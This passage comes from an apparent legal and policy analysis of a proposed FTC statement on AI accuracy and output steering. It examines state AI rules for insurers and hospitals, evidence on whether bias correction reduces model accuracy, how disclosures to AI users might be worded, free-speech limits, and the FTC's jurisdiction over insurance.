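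Alabama requires insurers to certify that the AI "does not rely on a group dataset". Read literally, that could exclude almost any statistical model, since such models learn from many people's records, and an insurer that followed the literal wording might give up a useful prediction. Colorado instead bars AI from basing its decisions "solely on group data", which allows a model to learn from other patients as long as it also considers the current one. Alabama's clause is arguably the clearest case in the 2026 laws of a state rule that could reduce accuracy, but it does not concern race or sex. The state's insurance department could resolve the problem in the rules it must write by interpreting the clause as a ban on ignoring the individual patient.

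**Group differences.** The FTC's theory matters mainly for demands concerning differences between groups. In coverage decisions, these come from the discrimination clauses in Alabama, Colorado, California and Maryland, and perhaps from Washington's requirement of fair and equitable use. In clinical care, they come from Bonta's advice and the federal rule. Like SB 26-189, these measures put pressure on companies to change a model but don't order them to. None of them requires a company to adjust a score by a particular amount or to equalize results between groups.

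Colorado's clause is the strongest of these for insurers because it is linked to the 2021 statute, and Bonta's advice is the most specific for hospitals. The hospital score carries a greater risk of deception because a vendor may correct it for California customers and sell the corrected version elsewhere without telling anyone.

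## Whether correcting for bias makes a model less accurate

The FTC's argument about state law rests on the factual claim that correcting a model for bias makes its answers worse. In a footnote quoted in the ACLU's comment (2026), the FTC echoes Trump's warning that anti-discrimination laws may "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a difference between groups. The National Consumer Law Center replies that removing bias "makes systems more accurate, not less". Each claim is true of some corrections, depending on what the model is supposed to predict and whether its data are right.

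### Accurate at what, and for whom

Measuring a model's accuracy requires choosing a target, the quantity the model should predict. Of the two equally ill patients described earlier, one received $12,000 of care and the other $7,000. A score that predicted both amounts exactly would measure spending perfectly, but it would measure illness poorly because it would rate one patient higher than the other.

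Accuracy also depends on the population. Suppose a company retrains a model, and the share of patients it classifies correctly falls from 95% to 93% for white patients and rises from 75% to 85% for Black patients. The table shows the effect at two hospitals where every patient is either white or Black.

| Hospital's patients | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% white, 10% Black | 93% | 92.2% |
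| 50% white, 50% Black | 85% | 89% |

The same correction lowers overall accuracy at one hospital and raises it at the other. A company that reported only a national average would hide both results.

A model's accuracy also depends on how people count errors. If 3% of patients have a disease, a model that declares everyone healthy is right 97% of the time but useless, because it finds no sick patients. Hospitals therefore usually want to know how many sick patients a model finds and how many healthy ones it flags by mistake.

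Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), criticize the FTC for giving little thought to how the meaning of accuracy varies between systems. Their joint comment says accuracy is a clear idea for a model that diagnoses disease from labeled data, vaguer for one that evaluates job applicants, and incoherent for the overall behavior of a chatbot. That ranking is helpful, but the hospital score shows that accuracy can be clearly defined even for a medical model and still measure the wrong thing. The score's developer can check every spending forecast against the bills and still not know whether the score identified the sickest patients.

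### The score that predicted spending

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a real counterpart to the hospital score, a commercial score that health systems used to pick patients for extra care. At the hospital they studied, patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

Outside researchers rarely get to see how a commercial model works, but in this case they had the scores, the insurance claims used to produce them and the patients' later medical records. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The score did not use race as an input.

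The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the cutoff for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia.

The score predicted spending almost equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The problem was that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons, including transport, work and child care, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination. They conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on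 health".

**Changing the target.** To find out how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in their target. They left race out of all three, trained them on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table, from Obermeyer and colleagues' results, describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
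|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic illnesses instead of total costs raised the share of Black patients in the highest-ranked group from 14.1% to 26.7%. The new model was better at finding sick patients, since this group accounted for about 41% more of the chronic illness in the test data than the old model's highest-ranked group. It was worse at predicting costs, since the group accounted for about 27% less of the spending.

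A larger change often quoted from this study, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The change shows how large the disparity was under the original score, but none of the models they trained produced it.

The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They didn't need race as an input or a special fairness technique.

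*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical center. The manufacturer's national check partly addresses this concern, but it covered the same product. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite an actuarial review that measured the accuracy of the ten most widely used tools of this kind by how well they predicted cost. Other products may well have the same problem, but a buyer would have to test each one.

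A model trained on chronic illnesses could still rank people with poor access to care too low, because they may have illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. Illness is also only a stand-in for what the hospital wants to know, which is who would benefit most from a nurse's help.

Doctors who reviewed the original score corrected little of its bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had picked the same number of patients by predicted illness. This is a warning for states that rely on human review, although these doctors were choosing patients for a program, not checking an insurer's denials.

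### Why an extra input can make a model worse

If a model predicts the wrong target, even an input that improves its predictions can harm its users. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) argues that more information does not always benefit a model, contrary to common belief. It revisits the hospital program to show how the choice of inputs interacts with a flawed target.

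How far a patient lives from a clinic helps predict her spending but may be a poor guide to how ill she is. When the hospital score uses distance, it predicts spending better but ranks remote patients lower than equally ill patients who live nearby. If the company removes distance, the score predicts spending less accurately but may become better at finding sick people. A regulator who measured accuracy only by spending would conclude that removing distance had made the score worse.

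Developers can look for such problems before they build a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a tool called AEquity, which measures how easily a model can learn each possible target for each group. The researchers tried it on health care claims, choosing among total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. They report that 1,024 patient records, about 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased target. The sample had equal numbers of Black and white patients. A developer that finds the problem this early can choose a better target before any customer relies on the old one.

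### Data that leave people out

A developer can choose the right target and still have too little data about some groups, as with genetic risk scores. These scores add up the small effects of many DNA variants to estimate someone's chance of developing a disease such as diabetes. In a 2019 analysis in *Nature Genetics*, Martin and colleagues reported that about 79% of participants in the underlying studies had European ancestry. Across 17 traits, the scores were on average 78% less accurate for people of African ancestry than for people of European ancestry, measured by how much of the variation in each trait the scores explained.

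One reason is that these studies often identify a DNA marker near the variant responsible for a disease, rather than the variant itself. The marker and the variant may usually occur together in European populations but not in African ones. A score built on the marker would then predict disease much less accurately in African populations.

Adding more people of African ancestry to the studies addresses the cause. It gives the model information it lacked, which improves its predictions, and accuracy for Europeans need not fall. A company could instead shift everyone's results so that each ancestry group has the same average score. This also counts as bias correction, but it would remove a visible gap without improving predictions of who will fall ill.

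ZwillGen gives facial recognition as another example. Early systems were trained mostly on white, male faces and did poorly on women and people with darker skin. ZwillGen says that better training data have since made the technology work equally well for everyone. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law still lists it among technologies that are less accurate for some groups, citing a 2024 report by the National Academies. In both accounts, correcting the bias means making the systems more accurate.

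### When a correction makes prices less accurate

Some gaps between groups are real, and a company that removes a real gap from its predictions makes them less accurate. Suppose a health insurer covers two equally large groups, with recorded costs averaging $1,000 per person a year in one and $1,400 in the other. Its model has inputs that track the groups closely enough to charge each group its recorded average. To eliminate the difference, the insurer charges everyone $1,200 instead.

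If the records are right, the old prices matched each group's average cost, and the new price is $200 too high for the cheaper group and $200 too low for the other, so the FTC's premise is correct in this case.

Suppose part of the recorded gap is an artifact of how the records arose, not a real difference in cost. A few unusually large claims might have fallen in one group by chance, or the insurer's staff might have rejected valid claims from the other. The table assumes the overall average of $1,200 is right.

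| True average costs | Share of the recorded gap that is an artifact | Error with prices from the records | Error with a single price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 and $1,400 | None | $0 | $200 |
| $1,100 and $1,300 | Half | $100 | $100 |
| $1,150 and $1,250 | Three quarters | $150 | $50 |

The single price is more accurate only if more than half the gap is an artifact. At exactly half, the two ways of setting prices are equally inaccurate.

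The insurer has a better choice than either if it can work out which part of the gap is false. In the second row, it could charge $1,100 and $1,300 and match both averages exactly. A rule that requires insurers to remove unjustified differences therefore threatens accuracy less than one that requires equal prices. Colorado's 2021 insurance statute is closer to the first kind of rule, because it allows burdens that are reasonably related to an insurer's costs.

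The chance of a large artifact varies by product. Deaths are much easier to record correctly than illnesses, so a life insurer that finds a gap in death rates has less reason to think the gap is an artifact. If credit history helped predict deaths and the data company drops it from its pricing model, the model will probably become less accurate.

The loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the insurer should keep the input. If death rates differ by race, then race and its proxies would help predict deaths. American life insurers openly charged Black customers more well into the 20th century and justified it with mortality statistics. When legislators ban the use of race or its proxies, they may deliberately accept some loss of accuracy. The FTC's critics would have a stronger argument if they admitted that such bans can reduce accuracy and defended that choice.

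### Kidney function, a disputed correction

Removing race from kidney-function equations is harder to classify. The older equation, which raised the estimate for Black patients, is one of the examples in HHS's letter to hospitals. In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race.

Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, published a test of it that year in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared estimates from several equations with direct measurements of how much blood people's kidneys filtered, in milliliters per minute adjusted for body size. The table shows the median error for each group.

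| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Older equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Older equation with the race adjustment deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New equation without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Simply deleting the adjustment nearly doubled the size of the typical error for Black participants. The new equation's typical error for them was smaller than that, but it was about as large as the original equation's and in the opposite direction. For everyone else, the typical error grew from 0.5 to 3.9 with the new equation, and the difference between the groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5. By these figures, the correction made the equation less accurate.

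Supporters of the change can answer that the direction of an error matters as well as its size. Overestimating a Black patient's kidney function can keep her off a transplant list, whereas underestimating it may bring her to a specialist sooner. They also object to the race adjustment because race is a social category and a poor guide to any one person's kidneys, and because the older equation had no sensible way to handle patients of mixed ancestry. Every equation in the study produced estimates within 30% of the measured value for at least 85% of the people in each group, so the differences were modest for most patients.

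But an estimate that is too low can also do harm. Doctors use kidney function to decide who may donate a kidney and to set drug doses, so a patient could get too little of a drug she needs. The new equation gives higher estimates for patients who aren't Black, which could delay diagnosis of their kidney disease. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how one weighs these errors, and that can't be decided from the measurements alone.

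Adding a second blood test reduces the conflict. Inker and colleagues found that equations without race that used both creatinine, the usual marker, and a protein called cystatin C were more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups. As with genetic scores, better information helped more than an adjustment could, but the second test adds to the cost.

### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

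Even a company with perfect records has to decide what it means for a model to treat groups equally. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) lists several common definitions. Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to flag the same share of the people with the condition in each group. Equalized odds requires this too, and also that the model wrongly flag the same share of the people without the condition in each group.

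These goals conflict with another reasonable one, that a positive result should be equally reliable for everyone. Chouldechova (2017) proved this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* while studying COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. The company behind the score answered that defendants labeled high-risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both claims were true of the data, which covered 6,150 Black and white defendants in a Florida county.

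Chouldechova explained the result with one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The terms are easier to follow in a medical setting, where a model flags patients who may have a disease:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group that has the disease.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who really have it.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of patients with the disease whom the model misses.
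- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of patients without the disease whom the model flags by mistake.

The equation follows from counting patients. The model correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group flagged by mistake, and dividing that by the share who are healthy, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

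Suppose a model has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The disease affects 30% of group A and 10% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 300 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 210 | 70 |
| Missed | 90 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged | 140 | About 47 |
| People without the disease | 700 | 900 |
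| False positive rate | 20% | 5.2% |

The model's flags are correct equally often in both groups, and it misses the same share of sick people in each. But a healthy person in group A is almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. Group A has more sick people, so the model flags more people there. Because the same share of flags is wrong in both groups, group A has more wrong flags, spread over fewer healthy people.

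The company could equalize the false positive rates only by giving up something else. It could raise the rate in group B to 20% by flagging more healthy people, but this would find no more sick people, and only 28% of the flags in that group would be correct. Or it could flag fewer people in group A while keeping the flags equally reliable, but it would miss about 82% of the sick people there instead of 30%. A more accurate model would reduce all these errors, but the conflict disappears only if the groups have the same base rate or the model raises no false alarms.

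For that reason, no method of bias correction can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. A company that corrects one gap may open another, and a critic can then use equally accurate figures to describe the corrected model as biased. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a similar conflict was unavoidable.

Better data can still reduce the conflict if the base rates are wrong. Suppose doctors had underdiagnosed the disease in group B, and its true rate there was also 30%. The reason for the different error rates would then be gone. So a developer should check whether the difference in base rates is real before choosing between definitions of fairness.

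A state could make compliance impossible if it required equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equally reliable flags all at once. None of the state insurance and health care measures described above requires all three. Most let the company choose how to measure bias, which also leaves it responsible for the trade-off.

### The FTC's premise and its critics' reply

The FTC is right that a company can make a model less accurate to reduce a gap between groups. The single insurance price does this when the recorded costs are correct, and the new kidney equation did it by one reasonable measure. But the FTC is wrong if it treats these cases as the usual result of bias correction. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the FTC warns of companies that might suppress accuracy for "so-called 'equity'". In that warning, the FTC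 assumes that the uncorrected output was accurate. In the hospital study, the uncorrected score ranked sick Black patients below healthier white ones, and the correction made it better at the task the hospital had bought it for.

The civil rights groups' argument is strongest when a model learns from wrong records or predicts the wrong thing. The ACLU cites a LinkedIn system that favored male candidates because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law asks how it could be deceptive to fix a tenant screening tool that rejects Black applicants and accepts white applicants in the same position. If those applicants are equally likely to pay their rent, treating them differently is an error, and fixing it makes the tool more accurate.

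This example doesn't cover the hard cases, in which groups differ, on average, in what a company wants to predict. Disparate impact law applies to those cases too. The Lawyers' Committee replies that such predictive systems can't reliably forecast human behavior. That is a good reason to distrust confident claims of accuracy, but removing a useful input can still make a weak predictor less accurate.

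Critics also tend to describe the hospital study loosely. In Free Press's comment, Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) say the algorithm dispensed medical funding and attribute the gap to differences in patients' wealth and spending power. The hospital actually used the score to choose patients for extra care, all the patients had insurance, and the researchers gave several explanations besides poverty. The study still supports Free Press's main point, since the flawed target produced the racial gap. But it shows only that one kind of correction improved one kind of prediction, so it can't support the National Consumer Law Center's general statement that removing bias makes systems more accurate.

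Whether correcting for bias makes a model less accurate depends largely on the kind of correction. Adding data about people for whom the model works badly usually helps and seldom makes it much less accurate for others. Choosing a target closer to what the customer wants improves the model for that customer, though it may make it worse for someone with a different purpose. Dropping an input can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the input predicts the real outcome or only the flawed record of it. Equalizing results directly poses the greatest risk to accuracy, because it removes real differences along with false ones.

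The company behind the hospital score could therefore make a strong case that it improved its model by retraining it to predict illness. The data company that supplies the life insurer would often have a weaker case that dropping credit history improved its model. To judge either claim, the FTC would have to identify what the customer wanted to predict, then compare how accurately the old and new models predict it for the people the customer serves.

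## What users would have to be told

A company that corrects its model can lower the risk of a deception case by telling users about the correction. In the draft statement, the FTC says a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by being truthful about its model's aims. The company must make clear that it puts other objectives ahead of the ones users asked for or would expect.

### What the FTC expects of a warning

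The FTC would judge a warning by the net impression, which is what a reasonable consumer takes from a product's advertising, design and disclosures as a whole. A technically correct notice can fail if the rest of the product suggests something else, as the health law firm Hall Render explains in *FTC Proposes Section 5 Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026). If the company behind the hospital score prints "finds your sickest patients" at the top of every screen, a sentence on page 30 of the contract about spending data won't change what a nurse believes.

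The FTC says a disclaimer hidden in terms of service is not enough. The more a warning contradicts what users would otherwise believe, the more "persistent and prominent" it must be. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) takes this to mean companies should repeat their disclosures. Consumer Finance Monitor adds that a disclaimer must plainly dispel the idea that the company designed its system to give the most accurate answer.

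Sayyed calls this part of the draft faithful to the FTC's 1983 statement and to later court decisions. Under those decisions, a company can't correct a misleading prominent claim by contradicting it in fine print.

However, the FTC gives companies little help in applying the standard to AI. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that it doesn't specify what a warning must say, what form it must take, or when it is sufficient. Some lawyers still describe a "disclosure safe harbor", in articles such as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) and McDonald Hopkins' *The FTC Wants Your AI to Tell the Truth*. A safe harbor normally protects anyone who meets its conditions, but the FTC says only that a company "may be able to" avoid deception. A company that printed a warning could therefore still face a case over whether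 it was prominent enough.

### How lawyers and the trade press read it

In advice published on 31 July 2026, the last day for comments, Hall Render tells companies to start by comparing what they say about a tool with what it does. The claims to check include any about neutrality, reliability, clinical performance and suitability for a particular use. For the hospital score, this would mean asking whether a model that predicts spending can support a slogan about the sickest patients.

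Hall Render suggests that hospitals ask vendors how they validated a tool, what its known limitations are, whether they filter or steer its outputs, and how they announce material changes. A hospital buying the score could make the question about steering more specific by asking whether the company has changed the model to reduce differences between groups, and how any change affected predictions for patients like its own.

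The firm also wants hospitals' contracts to protect them if a vendor steers a tool improperly. It doesn't propose wording, but a contract could require the vendor to notify the hospital before each steering change and to pay the hospital's costs if it didn't. Colorado's ban on clauses that shift the cost of discrimination would probably not affect this clause, because the vendor would be paying for its failure to give notice. The ban could apply to a broader clause that also covered patients' discrimination claims.

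Insurance underwriting received much less attention than hospitals or banks, and the closest advice is for lenders. Consumer Finance Monitor warns that the FTC could describe bias testing and output adjustments by lenders and their AI vendors as suppressing accuracy. It says that disclosures in consumer-facing products will need to be "front-and-center". The same concerns could apply to a life insurer's pricing model, but its customers usually see only a price.

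Most other commentary was general. The trade publication PYMNTS, in *FTC Puts AI Developers at Center of Regulatory Crossfire*, repeats the law firm Sheppard Mullin's advice to audit a model's outputs as well as the public claims about it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) extends the practical lesson to businesses that buy AI. McDermott says that thorough documentation helps a developer explain output changes "as legitimate, rather than evasive". This helps both the hospital vendor and the data company, because a record made at the time of the change is better evidence than an explanation written after a complaint.

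In August, Paubox, an email security company that writes for health care providers, raised a different concern, that hospitals would have less oversight of AI if the FTC displaced state bias audits without replacing them. But Paubox describes Colorado's repealed 2024 act as still due to take effect and offers no advice on warnings.

### Who needs the warning

The managers who buy a tool have the strongest claim to a warning, because they read the brochures, sign the contract and can choose another product. Managers at the hospital buy the hospital score, and managers at the life insurer buy the pricing model.

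Nurses and underwriters may use a score every day without seeing the contract. A note beside the score would reach them, but someone who sees it 50 times a day will soon stop reading it. The company could instead show the note at a user's first login and after each important change.

Deception law is hardest to apply to patients and applicants. The ACLU says the FTC has long read "consumers" broadly enough to include businesses, workers and other people subject to a practice. Under that reading, a patient could be a deceived consumer even though the hospital bought the score. But someone still has to mislead her about something that matters to her decisions. A patient who has never heard of the score has no false belief about it and can't choose a different one.

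A patient's position changes if the hospital hands out a leaflet saying that its AI finds everyone who needs extra help, because the hospital has then made its own claim. A life insurance applicant has a better argument for a warning than most patients do, because she is deciding whether to buy. If the insurer advertises that it sets prices purely by risk, she might want to know that it left out information that predicts deaths.

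The warnings below are illustrations. Neither the FTC nor any state has approved such wording, and the facts in them are fictional.

| Reader | Hospital score | Life insurance pricing model |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | "Version 4 predicts chronic illness. Earlier versions predicted spending. We made this change partly to comply with state discrimination rules. In our tests, version 4 found more of the sickest patients but forecast costs less accurately. Results by race are attached." | "We removed credit history from this model after tests showed that it raised prices for Black applicants. The new version predicts deaths slightly less accurately. Results are attached." |
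| Daily user | "This score estimates illness, not cost. It may miss conditions that no doctor has recorded." | "This score does not use credit history. We removed it to reduce price differences between racial groups." |
| Person affected | "We use a computer score to help choose which patients our nurses call. It estimates how ill you are from your records. You can ask for help even if we haven't called." | "We use a computer model to help set your price. To reduce differences between racial groups, it leaves out credit history. This may make your price higher or lower." |

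The data company admits a loss of accuracy because its correction caused one. The hospital vendor reports a gain in accuracy for one purpose and a loss for another. The FTC might object that the vendor hasn't clearly said it put another aim ahead of accuracy. The vendor could answer that accuracy still came first for a hospital looking for its sickest patients.

### When the warning itself would mislead

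Suppose the vendor's lawyers, to be cautious, print "This score puts fairness ahead of accuracy" above every ranking. If retraining the score on illness had made it better at finding sick patients, as in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, the warning would be false. A hospital that believed it might go back to the old version, and its nurses would then call fewer of the sickest patients. The vendor would have misled a reasonable customer about something that mattered, which is how the FTC defines deception.

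The warning could also send customers to a worse product. A competitor that has always predicted spending has no correction to disclose, so a hospital comparing the two scores would see an accuracy warning on only one of them. It might then choose the score without the warning, which is worse at finding sick patients.

A change in FTC policy adds to this imbalance. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the FTC said it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims and that Section 5 doesn't authorize any discrimination claims. A company that leaves a racial gap in its model now faces little risk of FTC action unless it makes a false claim about the model, while one that closes the gap must decide whether it needs a warning and how to word it.

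For some products, no single statement about accuracy would be true for every customer. The same correction can lower overall accuracy at a hospital where most patients are white and raise it at one where half are Black, as in the earlier example. The company would therefore have to give results by group or test the model separately for each customer.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and its allies say that changes to comply with anti-discrimination laws make models fairer without reducing their accuracy. When that is true, a warning that accuracy has suffered would make ordinary quality control look suspicious. But a data company could mislead the insurer that buys its model if it did not disclose that a correction had reduced accuracy.

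Companies can also mislead users by overstating what a correction achieved. In January 2025 the FTC finalized an order against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without adequate evidence. A vendor that called its new score "unbiased" would risk the same charge, since removing one gap can leave or create others. Describing the change and giving the test results would be safer.

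Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest something similar for AI in general. They favor "model cards", which list technical facts about a model in a standard format, like a nutrition label. They also think developers could use test results to support claims they already make, but caution that many current tests of language models don't measure what they are supposed to. This is less of a problem for the hospital score, because its vendor can compare predictions with later medical records.

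### Whether a state notice could do the same job

Most state notices disclose that an organization uses AI. The FTC also wants users to know when a company has given its AI an aim they wouldn't expect. The table compares what some users are already told with what companies would still have to tell them.

| Reader | Notice under state law | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Life insurer buying the pricing model | Colorado documents and notices of material updates | The reason for the correction |
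| Colorado hospital buying the score | Usually none under SB 26-189, because of the exemption for health data companies | The correction, its purpose and its effect |
| Life insurance applicant in New York | Notice that the insurer uses AI and outside data | Any correction, and its effect on prices |
| Patient at a Colorado hospital | General notice that the hospital uses advanced technologies | What the score predicts, and any correction |

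The data company could serve both purposes with one text for the life insurer by putting its specimen warning at the top of the update notice that Colorado requires. It would also have to revise any old brochure that promised the best possible prediction of deaths, since the FTC would look at the brochure and the notice together.

Colorado's August draft rules would require developers to give customers "accurate expectations" of a system's known limitations, so the company could break the state's rules if it exaggerated the loss of accuracy to satisfy the FTC. The exaggeration might also mislead the insurer in violation of Section 5. The hospital vendor usually has no Colorado notice to build on, so it would have to write its warning from scratch.

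A shared notice for patients and applicants is harder to write. Where Colorado's full duties apply, people must get an explanation after an adverse decision, along with information about how to correct their data and ask for human review. A warning about the model's objectives would cover none of this, so it couldn't replace the state notice. Colorado also allows 30 days for the explanation, while a warning meant to prevent deception has to reach people before they rely on the product.

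An organization could add a sentence about the correction to the notice it gives before using the system, but fewer people will read a longer notice. Telling patients "you can ask for help even if we haven't called" is probably more useful to them than explaining how the vendor trained its model.

### Free speech and forced warnings

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, but advertisers have less protection. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that clients might still owe court costs. That rule covers required disclosures of "purely factual and uncontroversial information". In *NIFLA* (2018), the Court refused to apply it to a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion post notices about state-funded abortions.

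Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the FTC's warning falls outside the *Zauderer* rule because it would require a company to profess a belief that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy. They compare this to a loyalty oath. They also object that a company can't know in advance which words would satisfy the FTC, and may change lawful outputs just to avoid an investigation. But they accept that the government might be able to require companies to disclose facts, such as a model's training sources or the standing instructions its developer has given it.

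The ACLU raises a similar concern about the FTC's discretion. It cites a 2024 appeals court ruling against a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. The court objected to making a company state its views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

Two free-market think tanks object to both state AI laws and the FTC's plan. The Cato Institute says that developers make editorial choices when they train a model, and that state bias laws and the FTC would both interfere with those choices. Its example is Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which sends some risky questions to less capable models. Cato says the FTC's draft would seem to make this deceptive. But the FTC exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity, which weakens the example.

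In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the R Street Institute supports federal action against a "patchwork" of state rules but opposes using Section 5 for what it calls "algorithmic speech policing".

The FTC has a strong answer where a company has made a false claim. Sayyed notes that in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court again listed fraud among the kinds of speech governments have traditionally been free to restrict. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF agree that ordinary deception law may apply if a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another. If the hospital vendor falsely says it made no adjustment for race, the First Amendment won't protect that claim. On this view, the FTC isn't compelling speech, because the vendor can drop the claim instead of adding a warning.

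This answer works less well for companies that make no such claim. The FTC says users' expectations come partly from the "inherent value proposition" of AI as a tool for solving problems. If so, a company would have to warn users even if it toned down its advertising, and the warning looks much more like compelled speech.

TechFreedom (2026) points to a narrower precedent, the FTC's 2024 ban on certain impersonations, which left out misrepresentations that don't matter to a commercial transaction, such as political ones. Sayyed proposes a safe harbor for accurate, factual disclosure in the company's own words. It would cover the data company's sample disclosure to buyers, since anyone can check that the company removed credit history and how well the new model predicts deaths, but not a label saying that the company had put "ideology" first.

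### Whether an underwriting score is speech

The free-speech objections are strongest for chatbots, which produce text for people to read, although Sayyed notes that the Supreme Court hasn't decided how the First Amendment applies to AI outputs. An insurer uses a score to decide whether to cover someone and at what price, and charging an applicant $500 instead of $530 isn't a statement that can be true or false. The ACLU says that such decisions about jobs, housing, credit or health care are conduct, and that discrimination in them is illegal commercial activity, which the Constitution doesn't protect. It therefore rejects the FTC's suggestion that anti-discrimination laws restrict truthful speech.

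The data company's position is less clear, because it sells information to the insurer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite court decisions that treat software code and the spread of facts as protected speech. A prediction that an applicant has a high risk of early death could count as speech under those decisions. But a pricing score is more like a credit report than a newspaper article, and the ACLU points out that courts have repeatedly upheld the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates reports about individuals, as a valid limit on commercial speech.

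Treating the score as commercial speech would let both a state and the FTC act. A state could forbid a discriminatory price, because setting the price is conduct. The FTC could require the data company to describe its prediction honestly, because the insurer pays for that prediction and may be unable to check it.

The hospital score is a slightly harder case because a nurse may read it as advice about a patient. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court strongly protected what a licensed therapist says to a client as free speech, and a vendor might argue that its score deserves the same protection. But a ranking that determines whom a nurse calls is more like the insurer's price than a conversation. Even if a court accepted the vendor's argument, *Zauderer* lets the government require plain factual disclosures, such as whether the score predicts illness or spending.

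## Whether the FTC can reach hospitals and insurers or override state rules

The FTC can demand a warning only from a company it has the power to sue. Congress has largely kept the agency from regulating insurance and organizations that don't operate for profit. It therefore can't act against most hospitals, or against insurers for most of what they tell their customers, but it can usually act against the companies that sell software to hospitals and insurers. Whether those companies may stop obeying a state rule is a separate question for the courts.

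### Insurance and the McCarran-Ferguson Act

In 1869 the Supreme Court held that issuing an insurance policy was not commerce, which left regulation to the states. The Court reversed that position in 1944, so general federal laws on business, including the FTC Act, applied to insurers. Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act the next year to return insurance regulation to the states.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act (15 U.S.C. 1012) applies the FTC Act to the business of insurance only "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State law".

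In *FTC v. National Casualty* (1958), the Supreme Court held that a state's general ban on deceptive insurance advertising, with a system to enforce it, was enough to displace the FTC's authority over that advertising. The FTC had ordered two insurers to stop using deceptive advertisements for health and accident policies, though the states concerned already had such bans and officials to enforce them. It argued that these laws shouldn't count until a state had worked out detailed standards and applied them in actual cases. The Court noted that the FTC had not called the state laws a "mere pretense", so a law that exists only on paper might not count.

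The Court set a limit two years later in *FTC v. Travelers Health Association*. A Nebraska company that sold health policies by mail to people in other states argued that the FTC had no authority because Nebraska banned its insurers from deceiving people anywhere. The Court held that, to block the FTC, the regulation has to come from the state where the deception happens and has its effect.

Every state now has a law against deceptive insurance practices, so this limit seldom helps the FTC against an insurer licensed in every state where it sells. A state doesn't need a rule on AI to keep the FTC out. Under *National Casualty*, Alabama's general law on insurance advertising is enough.

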